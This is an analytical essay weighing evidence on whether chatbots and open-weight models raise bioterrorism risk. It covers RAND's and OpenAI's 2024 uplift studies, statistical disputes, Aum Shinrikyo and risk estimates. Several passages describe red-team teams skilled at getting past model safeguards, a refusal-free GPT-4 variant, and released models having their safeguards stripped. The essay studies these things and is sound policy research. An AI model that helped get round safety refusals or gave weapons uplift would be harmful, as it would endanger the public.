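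In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed his Politico colleague Brendan Bordelon, who had obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees voiced concerns. RAND staff had helped to shape parts of President Biden's executive order. Bordelon thought Open Philanthropy's grants specified a subject but set few other conditions, and he didn't claim that it dictated findings. But he thought that so much money for one subject made Washington's experts reluctant to voice doubts and turned the think tanks into "an echo chamber". He added that even critics thought most of the people involved sincerely believed in the danger.

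This account is more plausible than the claim that funders bought results. A funder can shape a debate without changing any findings, by deciding which questions researchers have time to study. But we can't tell from this account whether the danger is real, and there was money on the other side too. Bordelon pointed to Andreessen Horowitz and other venture-capital firms, which feared that effective altruists were slowing the technology down. Meta had a commercial interest in being free to publish weights.

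By the time California's governor was deciding on SB 1047, a blunter form of the charge had reached Congress. In a letter to Matheny dated September 13, 2024, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) accused RAND of helping to write an executive order that protected established AI companies. The senator wrote that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023, all for work on AI risk, although Politico had reported that nearly two-thirds of it was for biosecurity. The senator also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". The companies didn't own it, though the foundation had given OpenAI a grant and its main donor had invested his own money in Anthropic. The senator wrote mainly about censorship and did little to test the claims about biology.

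Researchers' motives matter most when the public can't check their evidence. Anyone could read the classroom paper and see that it had no control group, so its funding adds little to the criticism. With Anthropic's unpublished tests, or findings that SecureBio thought too dangerous to share, readers had to trust the researchers, so it was reasonable to ask what they stood to gain. The same reasoning makes the null results of January 2024 more credible, because RAND and OpenAI published them and critics had accused both of profiting from alarm.

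### Criticism from scholars of biological weapons

The day before the letter to RAND, biological-weapons scholars Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) criticised the alarm in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* without discussing anyone's motives. They objected to headlines suggesting that chatbots had put sophisticated weapons within anyone's reach. The US State Department sponsored the article, so it came from outside both the Open Philanthropy network and the venture-capital firms.

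Their argument fits 1a3orn's two tests, though they didn't use those terms. On substitution, they accepted that chatbots might make dangerous knowledge easier for non-experts to find, but thought, without giving measurements, that much or all of it was already available to anyone with above-average search skills. They also carelessly described the exercise they blamed for much of the alarm as a "thought experiment" with undergraduates, when it was a real classroom session that included instructors as participants.

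Lentzos and colleagues were stronger on the obstacles to making biological weapons, where they could draw on the history of weapons programmes. Living organisms change and react to how people handle them, so nobody can build a biological weapon from a recipe as they might build a machine. Weapon-makers have to learn through long trial and error, and Lentzos and colleagues considered the resulting skill a greater barrier than obtaining the materials. They called the anticipated risk from AI "hypothetical" and thought AI "in its current configurations" unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons in the next few years. They wanted a more structured assessment by governments, independent experts or a scientific body under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

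If the critics were right about the importance of laboratory skill, the main question is how much a chatbot can shorten the trial and error of learning it. The MIT exercises and Anthropic's tests couldn't measure that because they tested knowledge, not laboratory work.

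## The two controlled studies of January 2024

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study comparing people who had a chatbot and the internet with people who had only the internet, a comparison the 2023 exercises had lacked. Experts graded what the participants wrote, and neither study found a statistically significant difference between the groups.

Gryphon Scientific, the firm that had tested Claude for Anthropic, worked on both studies. It supplied 18 of RAND's 45 participants and two of its eight judges. It also wrote and marked OpenAI's tasks, and Rocco Casagrande co-wrote OpenAI's paper. People who had helped to raise the alarm in 2023 also helped to produce the null results, so it is hard to dismiss either study as the work of sceptics.

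### RAND's red-team exercise

Mouton and colleagues' main comparison used 12 teams of three people. The researchers wrote four scenarios, each with a different kind of attacker: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and a second chatbot, LLM B. The researchers assigned the teams at random. They did not identify the two models, which dated from the summer of 2023.

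Each team had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack, with up to 80 hours of work per person. RAND suggested that every team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew how to use LLMs. The participants had more expertise than the untrained people described in the 2023 warnings, though some had little detailed knowledge of past biological attacks.

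Four biology experts and four security experts then rated each plan's feasibility from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They submitted initial scores, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and scored the plans again. The researchers multiplied each plan's biological and operational scores and took the square root to get a single "viability" score, because an attack needs both halves of its plan to work. A plan with 3 for both has a viability of 3, but a plan with 5 and 1 has a viability of only 2.2.

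| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points less than the four teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, ordinary variation between teams would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. No plan reached 7, where the "satisfactory" part of the scale begins.

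The public worried mostly about biological knowledge, and teams with models scored an average of 0.75 points lower on it than teams without them. They scored 0.31 points higher on operations. Neither difference was statistically significant.

### What twelve teams could detect

The scores varied widely for reasons unrelated to the models. Even the four internet-only teams ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, and one of them used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario. Mouton and colleagues thought that the people on a team probably mattered much more than whether they had a model. With only twelve teams, eight of which had a model, a huge effect would still have shown up, but a modest one could easily have been hidden by the differences between teams.

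The published scores are enough to calculate how large an effect could have gone undetected. The first step is to find the standard error, which measures how far the difference between two averages typically differs from its true value by chance. The variance of the scores, a measure of their spread, was 0.34 for the four internet-only teams and 0.99 for the eight teams with models. Dividing each variance by its number of teams, adding the results and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.46.

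In a sample this small, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 standard errors either side of the measured difference, from about −1.25 to +0.80. The results are therefore compatible with models making plans more than a point worse or 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 would lift the average internet-only plan from 3.5 to 4.3, a moderate benefit that the study did not exclude. On RAND's scale, a 3 means significant flaws that need substantial revision, and a 4 means multiple flaws that need additional effort.

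RAND's exercise was better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. If access to a chatbot had turned poor plans into good ones, raising the average score by three or four points, twelve teams would almost certainly have been enough to show it. Even a gain at the top of the confidence interval would have left the average plan well short of satisfactory.

Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about one point. This is true only in a weak sense, because with a standard error of 0.46, a study like theirs would find a significant result about half the time if models added one point, and about one time in six if they added half a point. The lack of a significant result is therefore only weak evidence against gains of that size. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect, and RAND's study had that only for gains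 of about 1.4 points or more.

The researchers also estimated that they would need ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22. That estimate looks optimistic, because with 120 teams and the same spread of scores, a gap of 0.22 would have a p-value of about 0.13, well short of significance. Reaching significance would take nearly 200 teams, or 600 people working for up to 80 hours each.

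RAND's researchers also read the chat logs and questioned the teams, and they found no answer from either model that gave a team important information it could not have got online. The most troubling answers mostly repeated public material. This evidence depends less on the number of teams than the average scores do, but it relies on the researchers' judgement of what would be useful to an attacker. Together with the scores, it makes a fair case that these two models, as their developers supplied them, gave these teams little help.

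Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of existing LLMs, but they also wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". A study of 12 teams better supports the second, more cautious claim.

### Refusals and the extra teams

LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and the teams using it went back to searching the internet. Mouton and colleagues thought this probably explained why those teams scored so similarly to the teams without a model.

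RAND tested no model with its safeguards removed, which is a serious limitation for anyone applying the study to open weights. If a model scores no better than a search engine because it keeps refusing, the result reflects its safeguards as well as its knowledge. The researchers acknowledged the omission and warned that future versions of such models might be both more capable and less restricted. The limitation still applied when NTIA drew on the study in its report that summer.

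But refusals can't explain everything, because LLM B refused less often and its teams did worse. Its useful answers came in small pieces, which the teams had to spend time checking. One LLM B team told the researchers that it had got the information it needed, but then received 1.98, the lowest of the 12 scores. This is a reason to be cautious about participants' opinions of how useful a model is, which the Llama 2 hackathon had partly relied on.

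RAND ran three extra teams on the third scenario, all with access to a model. Two consisted of people who had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15 teams. They were the closest thing in the study to the novices described in the 2023 warnings, so their failure is somewhat reassuring. But RAND ran no similar team with only the internet, so the models might have helped these people considerably and still left them with bad plans.

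The third extra team consisted of experienced LLM users skilled at getting past safeguards. RAND added it after noticing how much trouble the other teams were having with refusals. It scored 5.24, the highest of any team and nearly double the average of the two regular teams that had LLM access in the same scenario.

From the chat logs and conversations with the team, Mouton and colleagues concluded that its biology came mostly from diligent reading of the academic literature, and that it hadn't relied on the model for its main operational ideas either. They therefore didn't think the result demonstrated what a chatbot can do once someone gets past its refusals. The score was also probably too high, because only four experts marked the plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would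 have put the team below the best regular plan. There was only one team of this kind, so nobody can be sure what made the difference.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI tested individuals over a few hours instead of teams over several weeks, which let it include more participants. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people chosen at random had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 had only the internet.

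Each participant had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Most finished in a little over three hours. The tasks concerned different biological agents so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. The experts who graded the answers did not know which participants had used GPT-4.

The biologists with model access had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, which filled part of the gap left by RAND's study. For security reasons, the students got only the standard version, and they spent some of their time trying to work around its safeguards.

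OpenAI scored answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether they contained the key steps) and for completeness (whether they contained the details needed to carry out those steps).

| | Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | Gain in completeness with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-4 made people faster or more inventive, or made the tasks feel easier. The company described the effect on accuracy as "at most a mild uplift".

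The gains in completeness may be overstated. OpenAI pointed out that language models write at length, whereas people using a search engine don't always write down every detail they find. Other features of the trial could have made GPT-4 look less useful than it was, because the model could not browse the web or use other tools, and a few participants with access to it never used it.

The table is weak evidence that GPT-4 helped experts more than students, because the two groups had different models. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and the company advised against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the groups. OpenAI designed a later test, for its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), to separate the effect of expertise from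 the effect of safeguards. It randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, the ordinary model or a version that did not refuse.

### The argument over a footnote

The dispute about OpenAI's trial centered on how the company decided which results were statistically significant. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time, so a single test has a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real effect. OpenAI ran 50 tests, one for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^50, or more than 90%.

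OpenAI accounted for the number of tests it ran by using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by that number. For 50 tests, the threshold falls to 0.1%. None of the differences OpenAI measured met the stricter threshold. But the company disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure and so made no correction.

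The correction makes true differences harder to detect. With 25 people in each group, a single test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average). At the 0.1% level, the true difference must be well over one standard deviation for the test to have the same chance of detecting it. This is partly why OpenAI's trial could detect only very large effects.

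Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, called the footnote "extremely dubious". In his view, the correction is for researchers who try many unrelated ideas and report whichever one happens to work. He argued that OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether an LLM makes people more accurate, and should have tested it once. He thought the company had underreported the risk, probably by accident, and that its results should worry people.

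A good defence of the correction is that OpenAI had five measures and did not present total accuracy as the deciding one. With different results, completeness or the number of people with very high scores might have seemed the natural choice, as total accuracy does now. Choosing a measure after seeing the results makes it more likely that an impressive finding is due to chance. Researchers can avoid this problem through pre-registration, and Marcus himself wanted a larger study of experts with a single pre-registered test.

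Two of his other arguments are weaker. One is that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to five coins all landing tails, a one in 32 chance. But the five results are not independent, because the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few of the better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task.

Marcus also picked out one of the five tasks, on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it. He called this a fourfold increase in success. But if five successes were distributed at random among the 50 experts, four or more would fall in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Picking one task out of five is also close to the practice that the correction is meant to prevent.

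He made a stronger point about which kind of mistake matters more. In most of science, the conventions guard more strictly against false alarms than against missed effects, because a false alarm wastes other researchers' time. But for a test meant to warn of a dangerous model, missing a real effect could be much worse. OpenAI agreed in its paper and said researchers would need statistical methods better suited to measuring risk. Given that, it could reasonably have put the uncorrected result in its summary instead of a footnote.

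The trial is best read as suggestive evidence that a version of GPT-4 without refusals helped biologists write somewhat more accurate answers. It needed repeating with more people before anyone could rely on it to show that the model helped or that it didn't.

### "No uplift", "at most mild" and "underpowered"

Many readers took a simpler message from the studies than the data could support. According to DailyAI, RAND titled its press release "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". The newsletter *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* described GPT-4 as "no more risky than online search". That is the least supported reading of OpenAI's trial, because participants with GPT-4 had higher average scores for accuracy and completeness in both groups.

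Semafor stayed closer to OpenAI's own wording. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, reported that the model posed "at most" a slight risk. Even "at most" is too strong, because it implies an upper limit that the trial was too small to establish. The true effect could just as easily be larger than the measured one as smaller.

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) argued that neither study was conclusive and that both organisations might have overstated their results. He pointed out that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants. That is a reason to worry about OpenAI's result, because the differences favoured GPT-4. In RAND's study, a significant difference would mean that the models had made the plans worse. A larger RAND study would be alarming only if it also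 reversed the direction of the result, which the confidence interval allows.

Walsh also criticised how the studies scored written answers. Under OpenAI's marking rules, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. RAND's scores showed that every plan had serious problems, but two plans with the same score might have failed for different reasons. He thought that learning where people failed, and whether a chatbot helped them at that point, could be more useful than another comparison of averages. Because RAND withheld the names of its models, other researchers could not check whether the result held for similar ones.

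He saw no easy way to decide who should do this work. A company that tests its own product has an apparent conflict of interest, while outside researchers can't count on access to unreleased or modified models such as the one OpenAI gave its experts.

Later papers have left out details when summarising the studies. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) lists RAND's sample size as 45, although the main comparison was between 12 teams that each produced one plan. It also states that all studies with an internet comparison found "a non-significant increase in risk", but RAND's teams with models scored lower. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe the RAND study as a test of GPT-4, although RAND never confirmed this.

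Researchers have since tried to prevent a repeat of these arguments. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, developers would state how large an effect an uplift study could and could not have detected. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work or worked at Amazon, want researchers to decide before a study what result would count as a material increase in risk. They did this in a large study where people with limited scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with or without a model. Some of the model-assisted plans received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons, so even with criteria set in advance, this study also ended without a confirmed effect for biology.

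RAND's result also applied only to two models from the summer of 2023, and the researchers did not estimate how far those models were from being useful to an attacker. Nearly two years later, RAND published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), which argued that flawed safety assessments may have created a false sense of security. Despite their opposite headlines, the two papers don't contradict each other, because they are about different generations of models.

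### Plans on paper

Both studies assessed written work. RAND's judges scored plans, and OpenAI's graders scored answers to research questions. Neither study required participants to grow, make or test anything.

The lack of laboratory work gave sceptics one of their better arguments. After RAND published a preliminary report in October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that an LLM might save a person a little time over a search engine, and asked whether that person would know how to do the hard laboratory work. DailyAI thought that RAND's January results confirmed his view. The results were consistent with his claim about saving time, but they couldn't confirm his doubt about laboratory skill, because the study didn't test it. Mouton and colleagues did expect carrying out a plan to be harder than writing one.

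The same limitation also makes the null results less reassuring. A model that adds little to a written plan might still help someone work out why an experiment keeps failing, and neither study tested this. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a large gap between designing a threat with an AI system and carrying out the design, especially for people without relevant expertise. Only later laboratory trials began to measure how much a model helps people with the practical work.

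## Freely available information and the record of past attacks

Many sceptics thought a chatbot could tell a terrorist only what was already on the internet. Some of the participants in RAND's study agreed. One team told Mouton and colleagues that its model "just saves time" and seemed to have nothing beyond the literature. Sceptics often added that a lack of information isn't what stops terrorists from making biological weapons, and pointed to how rarely anyone had used them.

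These two claims, which match 1a3orn's tests of substitution and blockers, need different evidence. Finding a fact online is enough to show that it is public, but showing that missing facts aren't the main obstacle requires studying people who tried to make a weapon and failed.

### Six questions about marginal risk

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues turned the first objection into a method. Most of them were academics, but some worked for organisations with a stake in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. They used threat modelling, a practice from computer security, to set out six questions that anyone should answer before claiming that open models make a kind of misuse worse. They then used the questions to assess one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse. For biology, they chose the Llama 2 hackathon.

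| Question | Answer in the hackathon paper |
|---|---|
| What is the threat, and who is the attacker? | Clear: untrained individuals could obtain and create pathogens that cause pandemics |
| How large is the risk without open models? | Missing: no account of how such a person might attempt an attack without a model |
| What defences already exist? | Partial: covers the shortage of skilled people and existing immunity, but not controls on buying materials |
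| How much risk do open models add? | Missing: no comparison with the internet, and no evidence on how well closed models resist misuse |
| How easily could society defend against the added risk? | Missing: proposes liability and insurance without evidence that they would work |
| What is uncertain or assumed? | Missing: no analysis of assumptions, such as how models will improve |

Kapoor and colleagues found gaps in six of the seven studies. They stressed that a gap didn't make a study wrong, only insufficient on its own to show that open models had increased the risk.

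The method can also produce findings against openness. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two other kinds of misuse, they found little added risk from automated searches for software flaws, but considerable added risk from faked sexual images of real people. People had already used open models to make such images in large numbers, and there were known victims, whereas nobody had comparable evidence about biological weapons.

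Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the questions do not help anyone weigh the added risk against the benefits of releasing a model. The questions also can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues warned against choosing a baseline that assumes closed models are safe. They also said that an open model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia merely duplicates an existing risk. That is true for a reader who would have found and understood the right article without the model.

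### Published is not the same as usable

The advocates thought a chatbot could do something similar for biology to what an accountant does for tax law. Tax law is public, but many people still pay an accountant because they don't know which rules apply to them and want someone to answer their questions.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, writes that many detailed laboratory instructions are public, but some leave out details and others are scattered across several papers, so a non-expert can easily get confused or stuck. OpenAI made a similar point about GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, in a passage that Lentzos and colleagues quote. The company saw a risk in the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" and make it understandable to a non-expert. Because this concern was already about public information, showing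 that the information was public doesn't answer it.

The results from RAND's extra teams offer some support to both sides. The top-scoring team, which had no background in biology, relied mainly on academic papers, and Mouton and colleagues thought the literature might be more worrying than the chatbots. But the other two teams could consult the same literature and finished near the bottom. Three teams are too few to explain the difference, but they suggest that some outsiders can make much better use of published material than others.

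Only a comparison of novices with and without a model can test this reply. Searching online for the facts in a model's answers isn't enough, because the person checking already knows what to search for. This weakens RAND's finding that its chat logs contained nothing important that was unavailable elsewhere. RAND's comparison between teams doesn't have this problem, though it was small.

Unlike a scientific paper, a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions when an experiment fails. A paper describes what worked for its authors, and Righetti notes that even clear instructions often need adjusting through trial and error. A model might suggest what went wrong, but only practical work can show whether the suggestion would help, and neither of the January 2024 studies included any.

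The advocates' remaining reply was that saving an attacker time is itself a form of help. How much it helps depends on where the attacker's time goes. If a project takes two years and includes two weeks of reading, a chatbot that halves the reading time saves one week. The saving would matter more if many people gave up during those two weeks, or if a shorter project gave the police less chance to notice it. Mouton and colleagues quote earlier research which found that having to avoid police attention with limited means severely hampers groups planning such attacks. Researchers would therefore have to measure how long whole projects take and how many people abandon them. The evidence in 2024 was thin and gave this reply little support. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-4 made participants in its study faster, and one RAND team thought the model it used might have slowed its work.

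### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what people learn through practice, or from working beside someone experienced, and can't easily put into words. Most cyclists couldn't explain how they keep their balance, and a beginner who read an explanation would still fall while learning.

Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* makes the sceptical argument that although instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, there is an enormous gap between having them and carrying them out. If only practice can close that gap, a chatbot that finds instructions faster makes little difference. The article suggests that some people in AI safety may therefore be overestimating the threat, at least in the near to medium term.

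But people use the term "tacit knowledge" for several different things. Righetti lists details missing from written instructions, the ability to work out why an experiment failed, and manual skill. A model might well supply a missing detail, and it might help with a failed experiment. It can't practise for someone, though it might tell them what they are doing wrong. Calling a skill tacit therefore doesn't settle how much a model could help with it.

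Brent and McKelvey criticised existing safety assessments for, among other flaws, relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their main examples was the Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik, who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They also drew on past efforts to document how to produce viruses, and concluded that language models can put into words much of what makes such projects succeed.

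Breivik's case is good evidence against the idea that amateurs can't do difficult technical work, but it is weaker evidence for biology. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow the recipe. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that Breivik's manifesto also advocated biological weapons, but there is no evidence that he acquired the means to make or use them.

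### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

Danzig was talking about Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that both sides have used as evidence. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. In the early 1990s the cult produced tonnes of material that it hoped would be deadly and released it around Tokyo, apparently harming nobody. It then turned to chemical weapons, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin killed 13 people. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the US Military Academy's Combating Terrorism Center, still cites the subway attack as a sign of how hard it is to build true weapons of mass destruction, even with scientists and money.

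Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, asked why the programme had failed despite its impressive resources. Much of the later evidence comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), for which Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed senior members of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek worked on the early stages of that research.

One explanation is that the cult lacked knowledge. Mouton and colleagues blamed "a lack of understanding" of the bacterium it used, and noted the concern that AI could fill such gaps. Sandbrink warned that AI might enable groups like Aum, "to potentially devastating effect". This explanation has some merit. Bleek writes that the programme's head was not a microbiologist and lacked tacit knowledge of bacteria, and that the cult probably never had a harmful strain. A competent adviser might have spotted the problem.

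But the cult had ample warning that its material didn't work. One batch caused no ill effects when members tested it on mice. A member reportedly fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness afterwards. The cult released it anyway, and a group that ignores its own test results might also ignore a chatbot's advice. The cult later dismantled its facilities because it expected a police raid, and it seems to have started again on its leader's whim. Bleek attributes the failure as much to this bungling as to the difficulty of the science.

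A chatbot might still have helped by giving the leader a second opinion. According to a passage from the Danzig report quoted by the forum contributor Christian R, repeated failures eventually convinced the cult that the work was harder than the head of the programme admitted. The leader came to suspect that American warnings about biological weapons were a trick to make terrorists waste their time.

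Bleek called the failure "over determined", meaning that if the cult had overcome the problem that stopped it, another would probably have stopped it later. This makes a tool much less alarming if it solves only one problem, but not if it helps with all of them. Suppose an attacker must get past four independent obstacles and has a 10% chance at each, which gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past all four. Raising the chance to 50% at one obstacle improves the overall odds to only 1 in 2,000, while raising it to 50% at all four improves them to 1 in 16.

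The experts whom Righetti interviewed similarly compared society's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The models that RAND tested were far from able to help at every stage, so Aum's case gave little reason to fear them, though it is less reassuring about a future model that could tutor a group throughout a project. Bleek also cautioned against generalising from a single, very strange group, and thought later groups might be less inept.

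### Thirty-six attacks in fifty years

Besides Aum, Mouton and colleagues looked at the Global Terrorism Database, maintained at the University of Maryland. It lists 209,706 attacks over about fifty years, of which only 36, or about 0.017%, involved a biological weapon. (RAND's report gives 0.0001%, which is too low by a factor of about 170.) The 36 attacks killed about nine people altogether, an average of 0.25 per attack, and the median death toll was zero. Lentzos and colleagues argued that if biological weapons were simple to develop, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded with them.

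This record is good evidence that biological attacks have been difficult, unattractive to terrorists, or both. The 0.017% figure measures how often terrorists chose biological weapons, not how often they succeeded with them. The death tolls are more informative about success, although failed attacks can go unnoticed. Japanese authorities didn't notice Aum's releases in 1990. When neighbours complained of the smell from a later release, police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. If the database misses failures like these, the true success rate is lower than it appears.

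The history is also a reason to be wary of confident warnings. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. In a 2005 survey cited by Righetti, experts gave a 50% chance of an attack with such weapons in the next five years. No biological attack in RAND's figures came close to causing mass casualties.

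However, fifty years is a short time in which to look for a very rare event. If the chance of a terrorist attack that causes an epidemic is 1% a year, the chance of fifty years without one is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If the annual chance is 0.15%, the chance of fifty years without one is about 93%. The absence of such an attack is unsurprising in both cases, so it barely helps us tell them apart. By the usual 95% standard, it rules out only annual chances above about 6%.

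Those two rates are Righetti's estimates for attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people, where an epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths. He put the chance at 0.15% a year without help from AI. He thought it might rise to 1.0% if, with no new safeguards, AI helped attackers plan and gave another 10% of people with science degrees the ability to make a dangerous virus. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed his work, and their median estimates were 0.1% and 0.6%.

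Righetti's lower rate implies about 2,000 expected deaths a year, although biological attacks in the database killed about nine people in half a century. These figures are compatible because nearly all the expected deaths come from an event that hasn't happened, so a median death toll of zero is weak evidence about the worst case. Almost all of the period the database covers also predates chatbots. It helps answer Kapoor and colleagues' question about how large the existing risk is, but not how much a model adds to it.

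Righetti's numbers are still unreliable because they depend heavily on judgement. His 90% range for the higher rate runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year. He assumed, for example, that if AI made the work easier, people without a laboratory doctorate would attempt it twice as often. There are too few past cases to check that guess, but researchers can check his assumption about skill by having people do harmless laboratory work with and without a model.

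## Arguments from future models

Safety advocates could accept the null results of January 2024, and much of what the sceptics said about public information, and still want new rules. Their case was mainly about models that didn't exist yet, and it had three premises:

- AI models are improving quickly, so a test of a 2023 model soon goes out of date.
- Nobody can recall a model's weights, so a rule has to be in force before the first dangerous release.
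- A pandemic could kill millions of people, so even a small increase in its probability is a serious harm.

The estimates that best illustrate the last premise date from 2025 or later, so neither NTIA nor Governor Newsom had them.

### How long a null result lasts

Mouton and colleagues found no sign that two models from the summer of 2023 made plans for a biological attack better. How long that would remain true of newer models depended on how far the tested models fell short and how fast models were improving. The researchers listed among their key findings that they "did not measure the distance" between existing models and the knowledge needed to plan an attack, and they thought it prudent to keep monitoring.

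Those two models were more than a year old by the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but their age was easy to overlook. Walsh, for example, quoted RAND as concluding that "large language models do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, which sounds like a finding about the technology in general.

The advocates had good evidence that models were learning more biology. Casagrande's team had found that older versions did significantly worse than newer ones, and Righetti reports that scores on biological tests were still improving markedly in 2025. The advocates had much less evidence about how close models were to being dangerous, because such scores measure knowledge, not laboratory skill. The trend is a good reason to repeat the tests on each new generation of models, but we can't tell from it when a model will become dangerous, or whether one will. In 2023, Amodei forecast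 that this would happen in two to three years.

### Why a rule would have to come first

Developers of open models accept that they can't undo a release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which explains how the company decides what to publish, calls release "irreversible". Copies also spread quickly. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on the hosting site Hugging Face were general-purpose models less than a year old, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

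Careful testing before release doesn't stop people from removing an open model's safeguards afterward. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* reports that OpenAI delayed its open model gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety tests, and that after its release other people published hundreds of versions without the safeguards. OpenAI could still have learned from the tests whether the model was dangerous without its safeguards, which is the more important question for an open release.

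A developer can delay publishing a model but can't undo publication. This is a reason to wait when people are unsure about a danger and expect to learn more soon. The strength of that reason depends on what they would learn and how much harm the delay would do. If nobody runs better tests in the meantime, waiting only postpones the same risk.

The irreversibility of releasing weights is a reason to have a rule in place before the first dangerous release, but not to restrict every release until then. Timing the rule is hard because nobody knows which release will be the first dangerous one, and governments are slow. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones. If that is right, tests of closed models could give about six months' warning of what open models will be able to do. The federal inquiry into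 open weights had about nine months just to consult the public and write a report. A government that waited for a dangerous closed model before drafting a rule would probably be too late. It could instead pass the rule early and have it take effect only when tests reach a set result.

### Small probabilities and millions of deaths

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) considered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, "with a lot of uncertainty". An expected death toll is the number of deaths an event would cause multiplied by its probability, so the estimate is compatible with no deaths in most years and possibly millions in a rare year.

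He compared this with a world in which nobody publishes such models and companies safeguard their closed ones well. The estimate therefore measures the marginal risk of open release, and would be lower if attackers could easily get the same help from closed models.

Greenblatt put the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thought the open models would raise the annual chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%." An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33%, or an average pandemic deadlier than COVID-19. Greenblatt didn't explain the gap, although he mentioned that pandemics vary enormously in severity and that one widely reported attack might inspire others.

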